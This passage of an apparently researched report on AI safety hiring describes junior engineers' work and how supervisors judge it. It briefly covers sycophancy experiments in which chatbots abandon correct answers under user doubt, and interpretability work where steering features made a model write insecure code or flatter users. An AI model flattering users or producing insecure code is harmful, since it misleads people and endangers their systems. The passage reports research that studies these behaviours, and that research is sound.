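BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, heard something similar from hiring managers at more than ten organisations. In an undated summary, BlueDot says they wanted people who could "hit the ground running". It describes a suitable engineer as someone who has shipped good code at a large technology company or a fast-moving startup and can turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. Years of experience in AI safety were not necessary. The engineer should also be able to help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug, so these organisations evidently expected to have some juniors.

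BlueDot also notes that these organisations are small, with fewer than 50 people, and can't match the salaries at large technology companies. This explains some of the scarcity, because however many suitable engineers exist, few will take a job that pays much less than they could earn elsewhere. Employers have to rely on those who care enough about the cause to accept lower pay. BlueDot's profiles are composites, and its summary ends by recommending its own course.

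In January 2026, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, named research managers as a substantial bottleneck, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*. The jobs are hard to fill because people drawn to AI safety generally want to do research, not manage someone else's. Kidd contributed to both MATS reports, so his view does not independently confirm them. He thinks a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well, which suggests employers could fill some of these jobs with people from outside research.

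How much that would help depends on what the supervision involves. A manager from another field can keep a project on schedule and notice when a junior has been stuck for days, but probably can't tell whether a surprising result is real. Suppose a manager took over 2 of the 3 hours a week that the senior spends supervising each junior. The original team with two juniors would then run 9 experiments a week instead of 7. If most of the 3 hours went on checking results, the manager would help much less.

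### Getting changes into Gemini

Rohin Shah heads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. On 4 December 2025, in the same months as Teichman's interviews, he told 80,000 Hours that the challenge there was implementing things rather than working out what to do: "We have a lot of ideas." Over the previous year or two, he said, the team had come to need more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. In practice this meant more software engineering and less machine-learning research.

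Shah told Wiblin, the interviewer, that the obvious thing is hard to do because Google has to produce a single model. Gemini must follow instructions, speak many languages, run fast, behave safely and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements. Changing the training to improve one of them has unexpected effects on others, so most of the work goes into checking that a safety measure hasn't damaged something else. Filters outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem. Shah's team still valued conceptual ability and research taste, because someone has to design good tests of each measure and avoid tuning the measure to the tests.

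More engineers might not have solved this. Shah also said that the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, because each takes so long. If the limit is how many changes can be made to Gemini at once, extra engineers would help only by finishing each change sooner. Shah's team had only a couple of openings and was hiring quite a bit less than Anthropic and OpenAI. One opening was for an engineer to test models for dangerous capabilities and write the resulting safety report. Perhaps the team had reached one of the headcount limits that Teichman heard about at large organisations, though Shah did not say so.

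### What the adverts ask for

Adverts are more specific than interviews, because applicants need to know what the job is. Early in 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, advertised two grades of engineer. A job board labelled the lower grade, *Research Engineer*, as junior, but the advert for the higher grade, *Senior Research Engineer*, listed the same qualifications. In July the organisation combined its engineering and scientific jobs in a single advert for a *Research Engineer/Scientist*. Jobs at one company can also differ considerably. In the same year, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* to run exploratory safety experiments and a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* to build the systems that interpretability researchers use.

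| Job | Duties | Experience required | Who sets direction | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund for Alignment Research, 2022 | Baseline algorithms, fine-tuning, attacks on game-playing systems | None given in the announcement | The researchers FAR serves | Not mentioned for engineers |
| *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, FAR at 12 staff | Implement algorithms, run experiments | Significant software or machine-learning experience | Everyone on the project helps | Promised |
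| FAR.AI, current | Implement algorithms, run experiments, analyse results | The same | Engineers may propose directions and choose a team | Promised |
| *Research Engineer*, Center for AI Safety | Own experiments, train models, build datasets | A paper at a top conference, or research at a leading lab | Shared, with the engineer contributing | Part of the job |
| Center for AI Safety, senior | The same, "from premise to publication" | The same | The engineer, with an adviser's input | Part of the job |
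| Center for AI Safety, July 2026 | Own experiments, mentor others | Several papers at top conferences, or research at a leading lab | The research director | Part of the job |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | Exploratory experiments, tools for testing models | Significant engineering and some empirical AI research | Not stated, but engineers contribute ideas | Engineers help to write papers, with no promise of credit |
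| Anthropic, Interpretability | Build and maintain training and analysis systems | 5 to 10 or more years of building software, no research | Researchers' needs | Not mentioned |

The Center for AI Safety's "junior" engineer isn't new to research, since someone who has published at a top machine-learning conference has normally seen at least one project through to the end. The senior grade differs mainly in independence. A senior engineer takes a whole project from premise to publication without much supervision, and earns $170,000 to $230,000, compared with $140,000 to $200,000 for the lower grade. One would expect the Center to pay more for someone who needs less of an adviser's time if supervision is scarce, though some of the $30,000 difference may reward experience.

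The Center for AI Safety's requirements have risen as well. In an older, undated advert, it offered junior engineers $100,000 to $140,000 to run experiments and "assist" with papers, and asked for one co-authored conference paper. In its July 2026 advert, it asks for several, at the same pay as the lower grade earlier in the year. If the Center can ask for more without paying more, it probably has plenty of qualified applicants. The comparison isn't exact, because the July advert also covers research scientists. Still, the Center did fill the earlier job, according to its *Research Engineer* page.

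The July advert is unusually clear about who decides what. The research director selects and prioritises projects, and staff have substantial freedom in how they pursue them, including which leads to follow. So even though the director chooses the projects, the Center is hiring people to make many of the smaller research decisions.

Anthropic's interpretability advert comes closest to Jones's 2021 claim. The company writes that, as the research has matured, "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck". Representative projects include collecting petabytes of a model's internal signals and shuffling them efficiently, and building a system that lets researchers alter those signals while the model is running. The job pays $315,000 to $560,000 and requires no research experience, so the programmer with fifteen years at a bank could apply, but most students could not. The alignment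 science job pays $315,000 to $340,000 and requires some experience of empirical AI research, which rules out most people on their first project. A junior could still do some of its projects under direction, such as writing scripts that generate test questions for a model.

FAR.AI is more open to newcomers. It encourages applications from strong software engineers who are new to machine learning and offers them code review, pair programming and regular one-to-one meetings. It wants people at several levels of seniority to test other companies' models and maintain its computing systems, but more senior candidates for its research on deception, robustness and interpretability. A likely reason is that a supervisor can check more quickly whether a computing system works than whether an interpretability result is true.

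FAR.AI's pay gives a rough check on how scarce such engineers have been. The hourly contractor rate it advertised in 2022 comes to between $100,000 and $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year. It later offered employees $80,000 to $175,000, and now offers $100,000 to $190,000. These figures are not strictly comparable, because contractors usually cover costs that an employer would otherwise pay, and a nonprofit's budget may hold pay down even when engineers are scarce. Even so, the figures don't suggest that FAR.AI has had to keep raising pay to find engineers.

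The slogan was still in use in 2026, when AE Studio wrote in its advert *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, offering $180,000 to $240,000, that "the field's real bottleneck is capacity, not ideas." AE Studio is a 160-person consultancy that builds AI systems for clients. According to its advert for a project lead, outside researchers supply the vision for its alignment work and its own staff carry it out, which resembles FAR's original arrangement. Because AE Studio's business is supplying capacity, it has an obvious reason to say that the field lacks it.

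Only one source, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), counts vacancies. It covers the 69 jobs that eight safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Four (about 6%) were early-career jobs, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the advert asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 adverts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

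These figures come from a single day and cover directors and chiefs of staff as well as engineers. Some of the jobs whose titles don't indicate seniority may be ones a junior could do. Organisations also fill many posts without advertising them, and may do so more often in future. Shah said that receiving so many applications written with AI had made the DeepMind team less inclined to hold open hiring rounds.

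### Where the accounts agree

Most of these accounts are compatible because they concern different work. DeepMind can be short of implementers while nonprofits turn juniors away. Teichman found that research and production are separate jobs at the largest AI companies. Researchers try out new ideas, while implementation engineers fit the successful ones into a model without making it worse at things like coding or following instructions. The production work requires senior software skills that usually take years in industry to acquire, and nobody can study it outside those companies. The companies therefore rely heavily on their existing engineers, who already know the systems. If Shah lacks people to get changes into Gemini, a recent graduate of a training programme is unlikely to fill the gap.

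Employers who report a shortage of engineers nearly always mean experienced engineers, or describe work that requires experience. This is true of Jones in 2021, the large companies MATS interviewed in 2024 and Anthropic's interpretability team in 2026. MATS and FAR, both of which aim to bring newcomers into the field, most clearly welcome less experienced people. They may be right, and they have seen more newcomers at work than most employers have, but they also have the most reason to think well of newcomers.

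Both MATS reports describe a shortage of people to supervise those who run experiments, but only the late 2025 report emphasises it. The 2024 report emphasises experiments waiting for people to run them, though in it yams also says that a lack of managers kept research agendas from absorbing more Iterators.

Opinions differ on whether the field is short of ideas. Shah and AE Studio think there are plenty. Teichman suggests that training people who set research agendas may do the field more good than adding people to existing ones. They disagree partly because they expect ideas to achieve different things. Shah favours looking at what goes wrong in current models, forecasting perhaps a year ahead and fixing the problems with fairly ordinary machine-learning research. With that approach, the next step is often obvious and the work lies in doing it. Africa and Wentworth are thinking of problems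 that nobody yet knows how to state properly, for which a list of obvious things to do is not much help.

### What nobody has counted

None of these employers reports how many searches failed, how long jobs stayed open or how many candidates turned down an offer. These figures would be much more direct evidence of a shortage than adverts, which also have to make the job sound important. The interviewers also give few figures. Teichman calls the 2025 report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and one person conducted and analysed all its interviews. MATS chose whom to interview both times, and BlueDot and 80,000 Hours probably spoke to some of the same people, so the four sets of interviews are not independent samples.

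MATS also had an interest in what the interviews found. After the 2024 interviews it decided to favour Iterators when choosing whom to train, partly because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs. The 2025 findings, that there were too few supervisors and that demand for juniors to do execution work was falling, are somewhat more believable because they are less convenient for a programme that trains juniors.

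When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman answered that MATS had not explicitly assessed it, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. There may not be much to assess, because the people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. Those interviewed in 2025 were more definite. If they are right, Connectors will be more sought after by the end of 2027, and demand for junior execution will fall at some point between then and the end of 2030. Checking this would require counting vacancies of each type at the same organisations every year. The June 2026 snapshot is a start, but it sorts jobs by seniority rather than by kind of work, so it can't show whether a junior vacancy that disappears was for execution.

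## What junior engineers did on documented projects

The best public records of what junior engineers have actually done are guides by people who run experiments for a living and the notes at the end of papers that list each author's contribution. The most detailed guide to daily work is *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, by Hughes and Perez. John Hughes, who wrote most of it, had been one of Perez's trainees at MATS in the summer of 2023, so he knew the work from the junior's side.

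### One week of experiments

In an invented example week, a supervisor asks a junior engineer to find out how easily chatbots abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it. The week's steps follow the advice in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* and in the guide by Hughes and Perez.

On Monday the junior uses an ordinary chat window to ask several models factual questions, and replies to each correct answer that it sounds wrong. Perez recommends sending 10 to 100 messages like this before anything else. By the afternoon the junior knows that models sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged, that some apologise and then repeat the same answer, and that they seem more likely to change an answer when the user claims to be an expert.

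On Tuesday the junior writes a notebook, a document in which short pieces of code run one at a time and show their results underneath. The code sends a model 1,000 questions, follows each answer with a message expressing doubt, and records whether the second answer matches the first. After a trial on 20 questions, the junior runs it overnight on five models with four wordings of the doubt, for a total of 20,000 conversations. Hughes and Perez recommend using AI companies' slower, cheaper service for bulk requests for overnight runs.

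On Wednesday morning, the code in the notebook counts one model as abandoning its answer 40% of the time. The junior reads some of the conversations and finds that the model often only reworded its answer, which the code counted as a change. With a better comparison, the figure falls to 25%. The junior then plots this rate against model size. Perez advises using a logarithmic scale for quantities like size, because regular trends in language models often appear only on that scale.

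The plot shows that larger models give way less often. They may be less eager to please or just surer of their facts, so on Thursday the junior repeats the test using only questions that every model gets right ten times out of ten. On Friday the supervisor sees one plot, a few conversations and a proposal for the next experiment. Perez wants the proposal to come from the junior, who has looked at the results most closely and usually knows best what is worth trying.

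The junior engineer wrote perhaps a hundred lines of code in five days. They spent more of the week deciding what counts as a changed answer, noticing that the first count was wrong and finding a fair way to compare the models. The supervisor chose the question but made none of these decisions.

Choosing the number of questions also takes judgement. With 300 questions, a measured rate of 25% is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 by about 3. Using 10,000 would reduce the uncertainty to below 1 point but cost ten times as much as using 1,000, which is rarely worth it in the first week. Perez's recommendation of 300 to 1,000 questions is consistent with these figures.

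Most of a project consists of weeks like this one. Perez describes a shorter exploratory phase beforehand, in which a senior sets the general direction and juniors explore only the methods and details. Writing the paper afterwards takes two to four weeks or more, and longer for a beginner, partly because people tend to discover while writing that they need another experiment.

### From a chat window to reinforcement learning

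The junior in this example never trained a model. Perez recommends trying methods in the following order and skipping one only for a very strong reason:

1. Prompting: describe the task to the model in words, and rewrite the description when the model makes mistakes.
2. Few-shot examples: add between one and ten ideal answers to the prompt, and later as many as will fit.
3. Best-of-N sampling: have the model produce N answers and keep the one that a scoring program, often another model, rates highest.
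4. Fine-tuning: train the model further on examples of the behaviour.
5. Reinforcement learning: let the model practise, and train it towards answers that earn a higher reward.

Changing a prompt takes a minute. Fine-tuning takes longer and adds settings that can be wrong, such as how far each example shifts the model, so a failure may come from the settings rather than the idea. Reinforcement learning needs even more computing time and more complicated code. Ziegler lost a week to one faulty function in such code, and a beginner could easily lose longer.

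Best-of-N sampling can do much of what reinforcement learning does. If one answer in twenty is good, 8 samples have a 34% chance of including a good one, and 100 samples have a 99% chance. The scoring program still has to rank a good answer highest. Perez reports that the results often match or beat those of reinforcement learning, and cites WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web.

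Sampling can also expose a bad reward early. If a reward meant to measure helpfulness actually measures length, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will be long and rambling, and the junior engineer will see this within the hour. A team that went straight to reinforcement learning might train for days before discovering the problem.

Someone who wants to know what a kind of training does to a model must eventually train one. A commenter on the guide by Hughes and Perez suggests using a simpler kind of training as a stand-in where possible, such as fine-tuning a model on high-reward answers to see how it would behave after learning from a flawed reward. The same commenter warns against giving up on fine-tuning before trying at least 1,000 examples, because smaller runs are not very informative. A junior engineer in a hurry may therefore run too small an experiment and drop an idea that would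 have worked.

Perez advises beginners to compare a fine-tuned model's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, with the loss from guessing. On a question with two possible answers, a model that gives each a 50% chance has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the fine-tuned model does no better than that on new questions, the junior should look for a mistake in the set-up before blaming the idea.

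### De-risk mode and extended project mode

Hughes and Perez use the term "de-risk mode" for quick work that tests whether an idea is promising before anyone commits much to it. Perez does about 75% of his work this way, and tested the idea for one later paper in a notebook of about 50 lines. A team switches to "extended project mode" when the idea has passed its first tests and the project needs a lot of computing or several people.

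| | De-risk mode | Extended project mode |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Notebooks, which people copy and alter freely | Scripts and modules that the whole team uses |
| Review | Frequent talk about the aim and the next step, little reading of each other's code | Colleagues read changes to the core code before accepting them |
| Tests | Few, apart from reading outputs and looking for anything odd | Automatic tests, and checks that run whenever someone saves a change |
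| Interrupted runs | Start again | Resume from saved progress |

The difference is how much work a mistake would waste. Suppose a code review takes two hours and has a 5% chance of catching a serious bug. If the bug would force the team to repeat 80 hours of work, the review saves four hours on average and is worth doing. If the bug would waste only four hours, the review saves 12 minutes on average and isn't worth doing. Hughes and Perez say that code review found many bugs in their own projects, and that a single bug can mean repeating days or weeks of experiments.

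Rewriting a notebook as proper code catches some mistakes too. People can run a notebook's cells out of order, so a result may depend on a step that the author has since changed or deleted.

De-risk mode demands less software skill, so it is easier for beginners to start in, but they have to notice most of the mistakes themselves. Extended project mode provides reviewers but takes some of the senior's time. How much time a junior spends in each mode depends on the subject. In the comments, a supervisor of interpretability projects wrote that trainees in that area often wait only minutes or seconds for a result and spend almost the whole project in de-risk mode.

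Hughes and Perez also released two collections of code for MATS trainees working with mentors from Anthropic. One contains common tools, such as a program that sends many requests to a model at once. The other contains example projects to copy when starting a new one. Hughes and Perez thought the lack of such templates probably slowed new researchers down a lot. So part of the apparent shortage of engineers comes from each newcomer rewriting the same few tools, and one experienced engineer can fix that for dozens of people.

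The guide, which dates from early 2025, recommends AI coding help as essential, but the one autonomous coding agent that Hughes and Perez describe from experience got stuck on the wrong version of Python. With today's agents, the junior engineer in the invented week might write no code on Tuesday, but someone would still have to notice on Wednesday that the count was wrong.

### An experiment on debate

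Hughes was one of three joint first authors of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which began in this kind of arrangement. The paper examined whether a judge can find the truth by listening to two models that know more than the judge. This matters for alignment because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly.

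The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the judge could not. Each debater argued for a different answer to a question about the story. After three rounds, the judge chose between the two answers. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model.

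| Judge's accuracy | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The project required building a tool that checked the debaters' quotations against the story and marked the genuine ones, and a website where human judges could read the debates and record their verdicts. The team recruited 30 human judges, kept the 21 who did well in a trial, and used more than a thousand hours of their time. The order of the arguments biased the AI judges, so the team ran each judgement twice with the order swapped.

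Playing every possible pairing of the 20 debater versions would have taken 190 matches, so the team gave each debater four opponents and estimated ratings from those matches. They also made the debaters more persuasive without training them, using best-of-N sampling with up to 16 attempts, which worked better than having a model criticise and revise its arguments. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

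Much of the design predated the project. Other researchers had proposed debate as an alignment method in 2018, and two papers from 2023 had tested debates in which only the debaters could read the text. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic, who wrote one of those two papers, also co-authored this one. Perez is the last author, a position that machine learning papers usually give to the senior supervisor.

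Hughes, Dan Valentine and Akbir Khan were among the joint first authors. Hughes listed both MATS and Speechmatics, a speech-recognition company, as affiliations, and later thanked Speechmatics colleagues for tools he had borrowed from them over the years. He was therefore new to alignment research but not to software, much like the recruit Jones had in mind. Valentine listed only MATS and was probably a trainee as well. Khan listed University College London, which doesn't show how much research he had done.

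The paper is good evidence that people from a training programme can take a leading part in a large, well-designed experiment. But three people share equal first authorship, so the author list doesn't show which of them built the tournament, ran the human study or wrote the text.

### Scaling interpretability at Anthropic

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, are far more specific about who did what. They wanted to find human concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. As the model reads each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own, so the team trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few simpler parts:

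activations ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, which the team calls a feature, and each *f* says how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

(reconstruction error)² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

where ‖*d*‖ is the length of a direction. The second part penalises the network for using many features at once. The team set λ to 5 and trained versions with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any token. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Others responded to insecure code, flattery or deception, and by turning such features up, the team could make the model write insecure code or flatter the user. Templeton and colleagues say plainly that they had not shown any of this to be useful for safety.

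The penalty includes the length of each *d* because the network could otherwise shrink the penalty by making each *f* tiny and each *d* long. The team had previously prevented this by forcing every direction to have length 1. Trenton Bricken proposed putting the lengths into the penalty instead and ran the first test of the idea, on a related problem. Tom Conerly and Adly Templeton then confirmed that it helped here, and it was one of the project's bigger improvements.

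Other work was also divided untidily. Conerly, Templeton, Bricken and Jonathan Marcus ran most of the experiments on the training method. Nick Turner measured how reliably features matched their descriptions, with guidance from Adam Jermyn and Chris Olah. Emmanuel Ameisen and Joshua Batson designed and analysed an example of multi-step reasoning, which Brian Chen checked and extended. Most sections of the paper had several writers, usually including people who had done the experiments. Tom Henighan led the project, and Olah gave high-level guidance and wrote the introduction and discussion.

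Templeton and Conerly, the joint first authors, did much of the infrastructure work. They usually fixed failing tests, and Templeton organised a code clean-up that nine other people joined. So engineering earned the most prominent credit on this paper, as it had on the GPT-3 paper that Jones cited. An Andy Jones is also among the 26 authors, credited with the software that let researchers record and alter the model's activations.

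#### The engineering problems

According to Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Anthropic tried the method in 2023 on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. For Sonnet, the autoencoder alone needed several chips. Anthropic doesn't publish how many numbers are in Sonnet's list of activations, but if there were 4,000, an autoencoder with 34 million features would need about 270 billion parameters, more than GPT-3 has.

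Anthropic published its own account of the engineering in 2024. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, describes two main problems. The first was shuffling 100 terabytes of activations into random order. Activations from the same text resemble one another, so an autoencoder trained on them in their original order could learn patterns that came only from that order. No single machine could hold that much data in memory. The team's first program reread the entire dataset for each chunk of shuffled output, which took days.

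The replacement worked in several passes. Suppose a machine can shuffle 1 terabyte in memory and the dataset is 100 terabytes. The first program would have to read the whole dataset once for each of 100 chunks, or 10,000 terabytes in all. A two-pass program reads the data once, dealing each item at random into one of 100 piles, then reads each pile and shuffles it in memory. It reads 200 terabytes in all, a fiftieth as much. With a 1,000-terabyte dataset, a program that can manage only 100 piles at a time needs a third pass and reads 3,000 terabytes, compared with a million for the first program.

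The second problem was to search 100 million data points and show researchers which pieces of text most strongly activated each of the millions of features. The team split the data into parts, found the strongest examples in each and combined them over several passes.

These figures come second-hand from OwnYourAI.com, which sells this kind of system. Its summary gives 100 terabytes for the shuffle but also refers to petabytes, which is at least ten times more. Strad, a new graduate who summarised a recorded discussion among the team, also mentions petabytes, so the 100 terabytes may describe an earlier stage.

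According to Strad's summary, the team didn't build the better shuffle at the start because researchers had to judge whether they would use each piece of code once or rely on it for a long time. They redesigned the shuffle only when it was slowing their experiments enough to justify the effort. This is the choice between de-risk mode and extended project mode, and it is hard for a junior engineer because it depends on guessing what the team will be doing in six months.

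Nobody has published a ranking of these tasks by difficulty, but the nature of the work suggests which ones needed experience.

| Task | Who did it | Experience it probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the autoencoder across chips | Templeton | A lot, since a mistake can spoil the results without stopping the program |
| Shuffling the activations | Marcus, with help from Conerly | A lot, since some problems appear only at full size |
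| Software that manages linked jobs on the cluster | Conerly, Templeton and Henighan designed it, and Marcus built the core | A lot for the design, less for later additions |
| Standard runs for comparison | Conerly argued for them, and he and Marcus ran them | Some to see the need, little to repeat them |
| Pages that display features | Chen and Adam Pearce | Web development, but not research |
| Finding features relevant to safety | Jack Lindsey and seven others | Little programming once the tools existed, but careful judgement |

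A junior under direction could probably have done much of the work in the last three rows, but only because someone else had done the first three. The same connection appears in an interpretability advert, reposted by The Rundown AI, for engineers to build Garcon, a tool that gives researchers easy access to a model's internals from a notebook. One experienced engineer who builds such a tool lets many other people work in de-risk mode on a very large model.

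#### Who was new

Of the 26 authors, 12 had also worked on Anthropic's 2023 paper, including Templeton, Conerly and Bricken. Hoagy Cunningham was first author of a separate 2023 paper on the same method. The interpretability team was recruiting in April 2024, and it described its field as small but growing quite quickly in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Some of the other authors may therefore have been recent arrivals, though they may still have had years of experience elsewhere.

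Ameisen, for example, rose quickly as a newcomer to interpretability but already had experience in machine learning. In *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Ameisen described working in applied machine learning, writing a book on building AI products, and fine-tuning Anthropic's commercial models before moving to interpretability. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was probably one of Ameisen's first interpretability papers. About a year later, Ameisen was lead author of a paper on tracing a model's reasoning.

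Ameisen thought that carrying out an idea is often harder than having it, and that the most productive people do both. Ameisen said few people can have a cool idea and send "a little minion" away for three months to build it. If so, a senior-directed project works best when the junior reports back every few days and changes course, as in the invented week. Ameisen also thought interpretability was fairly easy to enter, because newcomers can study small open models on a laptop and don't have to learn many concepts first. Beginners can therefore do interpretability research on models too small to have the shuffling problem.

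### Two projects from 2026

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper about building alignment into a model from the start of training, comes closest to a clear division between seniors and those who carry out the work. Three people led the project together, ran the vast majority of the experiments, and led the writing. Three senior supervisors "shaped the vision" and gave high-level input, and one of them, Robert West, advised closely throughout. Others helped with early versions of the tests or worked only on the first stages.

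One of the three leads, Julian Minder, had support from MATS. MATS usually supports people early in their research careers, but this doesn't show that the project was his first or second. The three leads "drove the project from start to finish", which suggests that they made many of the decisions themselves. The seniors set a direction, and the leads seem to have done nearly everything else.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists who conceived the project and who carried it out. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton professor, conceived it with some help from outside collaborators. Peter Kirgis and Andrew Schwartz built the agents, led the analysis of their logs and designed the website. Kapoor and Kirgis drafted the paper. The project looks senior-directed, although the record doesn't show that either Kirgis or Schwartz was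 new to research. Kirgis is the first author, so here too building and analysing earned substantial credit.

The project studied AI agents doing research, and seven people outside the core team helped read the logs. An agent can produce more text in a night than one person can read in a week. If agents do more of the coding and running of experiments, a larger share of a junior's work may be reading what they did, which is the same task as checking the conversations on Wednesday morning but with much longer text.

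### What the records miss

Contribution statements are short, and authors agree on the wording among themselves. The one in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covers the whole project in about a hundred words. "Helped with early versions" could mean an afternoon of work or two months. Colleagues who hope to work together again have good reason to credit each other generously, and a junior may not feel able to dispute the wording with a supervisor.

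Published papers also give too favourable a picture of juniors. Suppose half of all juniors are strong and publish 60% of the time, while the other half are weak and publish 20% of the time. Three-quarters of published juniors will then be strong. Papers also overrepresent juniors whose projects happened to succeed, because someone who correctly shows in three weeks that an idea won't work has done a useful job but usually doesn't get a paper out of it.

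The help that juniors get is even harder to see. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), an Anthropic paper, thanks Olah in its acknowledgements for help framing the argument and Ameisen for help with the structure. Batson and two colleagues suggested several important control experiments, and Henighan and Craig Citro supported the software used for the main experiments. The author list shows none of this. Many other papers thank people for "valuable discussions" without saying what they contributed.

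The best decision in the invented week was Thursday's, to use only questions that every model reliably gets right. The junior might have thought of it alone, or the supervisor might have suggested it in a two-minute conversation. In both cases, the paper would credit the junior with running the experiment, and the project's code history would show who wrote each line and when, but neither would record the conversation.

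## How supervisors judge a junior engineer's work

A supervisor who meets a junior engineer for an hour a week sees very little of the work directly. Most supervisors have to judge it from messages, plots and conversation. Few say publicly what they look for, but Perez has done so and included percentages.

### Perez's criteria

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), Perez lists what his strongest collaborators tend to do and roughly how much each item counts. The first two items together make up "getting ideas to work quickly", which has 70% of the weight.

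| Criterion | Weight | What doing well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | The team agrees on an idea one day, and the junior reports the next day whether it worked |
| Getting things to work | 25% | The junior finds out why a method is failing and fixes it, sometimes where others have given up |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | The junior proposes next steps that the supervisor mostly just approves |
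| High-level direction | 10% | The junior notices that the project could answer a more important question, and perhaps builds a prototype without asking |
| Clear communication | 5% | The supervisor understands a plot or message with hardly any follow-up questions |
| Other | 5% | The junior helps colleagues, does dull jobs that need doing and takes feedback well |

Perez's measure of implementation speed includes writing code fast, but also designing the smallest experiment that would test an idea, asking for help as soon as progress slows, and recognizing when messy code has begun to slow the project. An engineer who types slowly but replaces a week-long training run with an afternoon's test would do well on this measure.

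These weights apply to experiments on language models, excluding interpretability. Perez adjusts them to each person's role. For someone on a first project that Perez has scoped, he gives execution even more weight because he is setting most of the direction, but he provides no separate figures for this case.

Perez describes the criteria as targets and thinks most people can reach a good or great level in 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice. He says he was actively bad at implementation speed about six months into his own research career, and began to meet some of the other criteria only after five years. A low score in the first month is therefore a poor predictor of how good someone will become, which is a problem for a fellowship that lasts three or four months.

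### What the supervisor gets to see

On most of the outside projects he supervises, Perez asks juniors to post an update after every full day of work. It covers what they did last, how it went, what they will do next, and anything slowing them down. Perez skims these updates and can take up to a week to answer a message, so each update has to make sense to someone who has forgotten the details. If a junior leaves out one or two facts about how an experiment ran, nobody else can interpret the result, and Perez may not see the correction for another 12 hours.

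At the weekly meeting, the junior shows slides with plots and tables, followed by questions and a ranked list of proposed next steps. Perez wants the list even from juniors who are unsure, because people who know the project less well find it easier to rank options than to think of them. The list also lets him assess the junior's judgement regularly. He and the junior meet alone every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss, to catch problems that wouldn't come up in a group. He thinks most juniors ask for too few extra meetings, and a fellow working with him at the time agreed in the comments.

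Hughes and Perez's teams also keep more permanent records. A table lists who ran each experiment and whether it has finished, and a dated folder holds each experiment's scripts so that anyone can run it again. A supervisor who doubts a plot can use these records to trace it back to the code. Before starting an experiment, the teams also ask what result they expect.

By default, the junior decides what to present. Perez considers it a good sign if a junior has too many results to fit into an hour and has to pick the ones that matter most for the next decision. But if one of 20 useless variations of a method looks good by luck, it is the one the junior is most likely to present, and the supervisor can't tell it from a real improvement without knowing about the other 19.

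### Scoring two engineers

Take two invented engineers, Kit and Noor. Kit finishes ten experiments a week but seldom reads the outputs, and three of the ten results are wrong. Noor finishes five, reads a sample of the outputs every time and reruns anything odd, so only one result in 20 is wrong. A supervisor who hasn't discovered Kit's mistakes might score them out of 10 like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Kit | Noor |
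|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | 9 | 5 |
| Getting things to work | 25% | 5 | 8 |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | 5 | 7 |
| High-level direction | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Clear communication | 5% | 6 | 8 |
| Other | 5% | 6 | 7 |
| **Weighted total** | | **6.8** | **6.1** |

Kit leads Noor by 0.7 points overall, because Kit's lead in speed is worth 1.8 points and Noor's leads on everything else add up to 1.1. If the supervisor moves ten percentage points of weight from direction to execution because this is a first project, so that speed counts for 50% and getting things to work for 30%, Kit's lead grows to 0.85.

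None of Perez's criteria covers whether the results are true. If the supervisor added a criterion for that, scored Kit 3 and Noor 9 on it, and reduced the other weights to make room, a weight of only about 10.5% would put Noor ahead.

Perez could fairly answer that these scores overrate Kit. Under his criteria, engineers score well for striking whatever balance of speed and code quality is best in the long run, and for running the right version of an experiment the first time. An engineer who has to repeat three experiments in ten is not fast. But mistakes lower Kit's score only if someone finds them before the project ends.

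Kit may still be the better person to have early in a project. Kit runs ten experiments a week and gets three wrong, which leaves seven correct results, while Noor produces fewer than five. A team that is still choosing among ideas can tolerate some false successes, because somebody will test a promising idea again before building on it. False failures do more harm at this stage, because nobody goes back to an idea that seems not to work.

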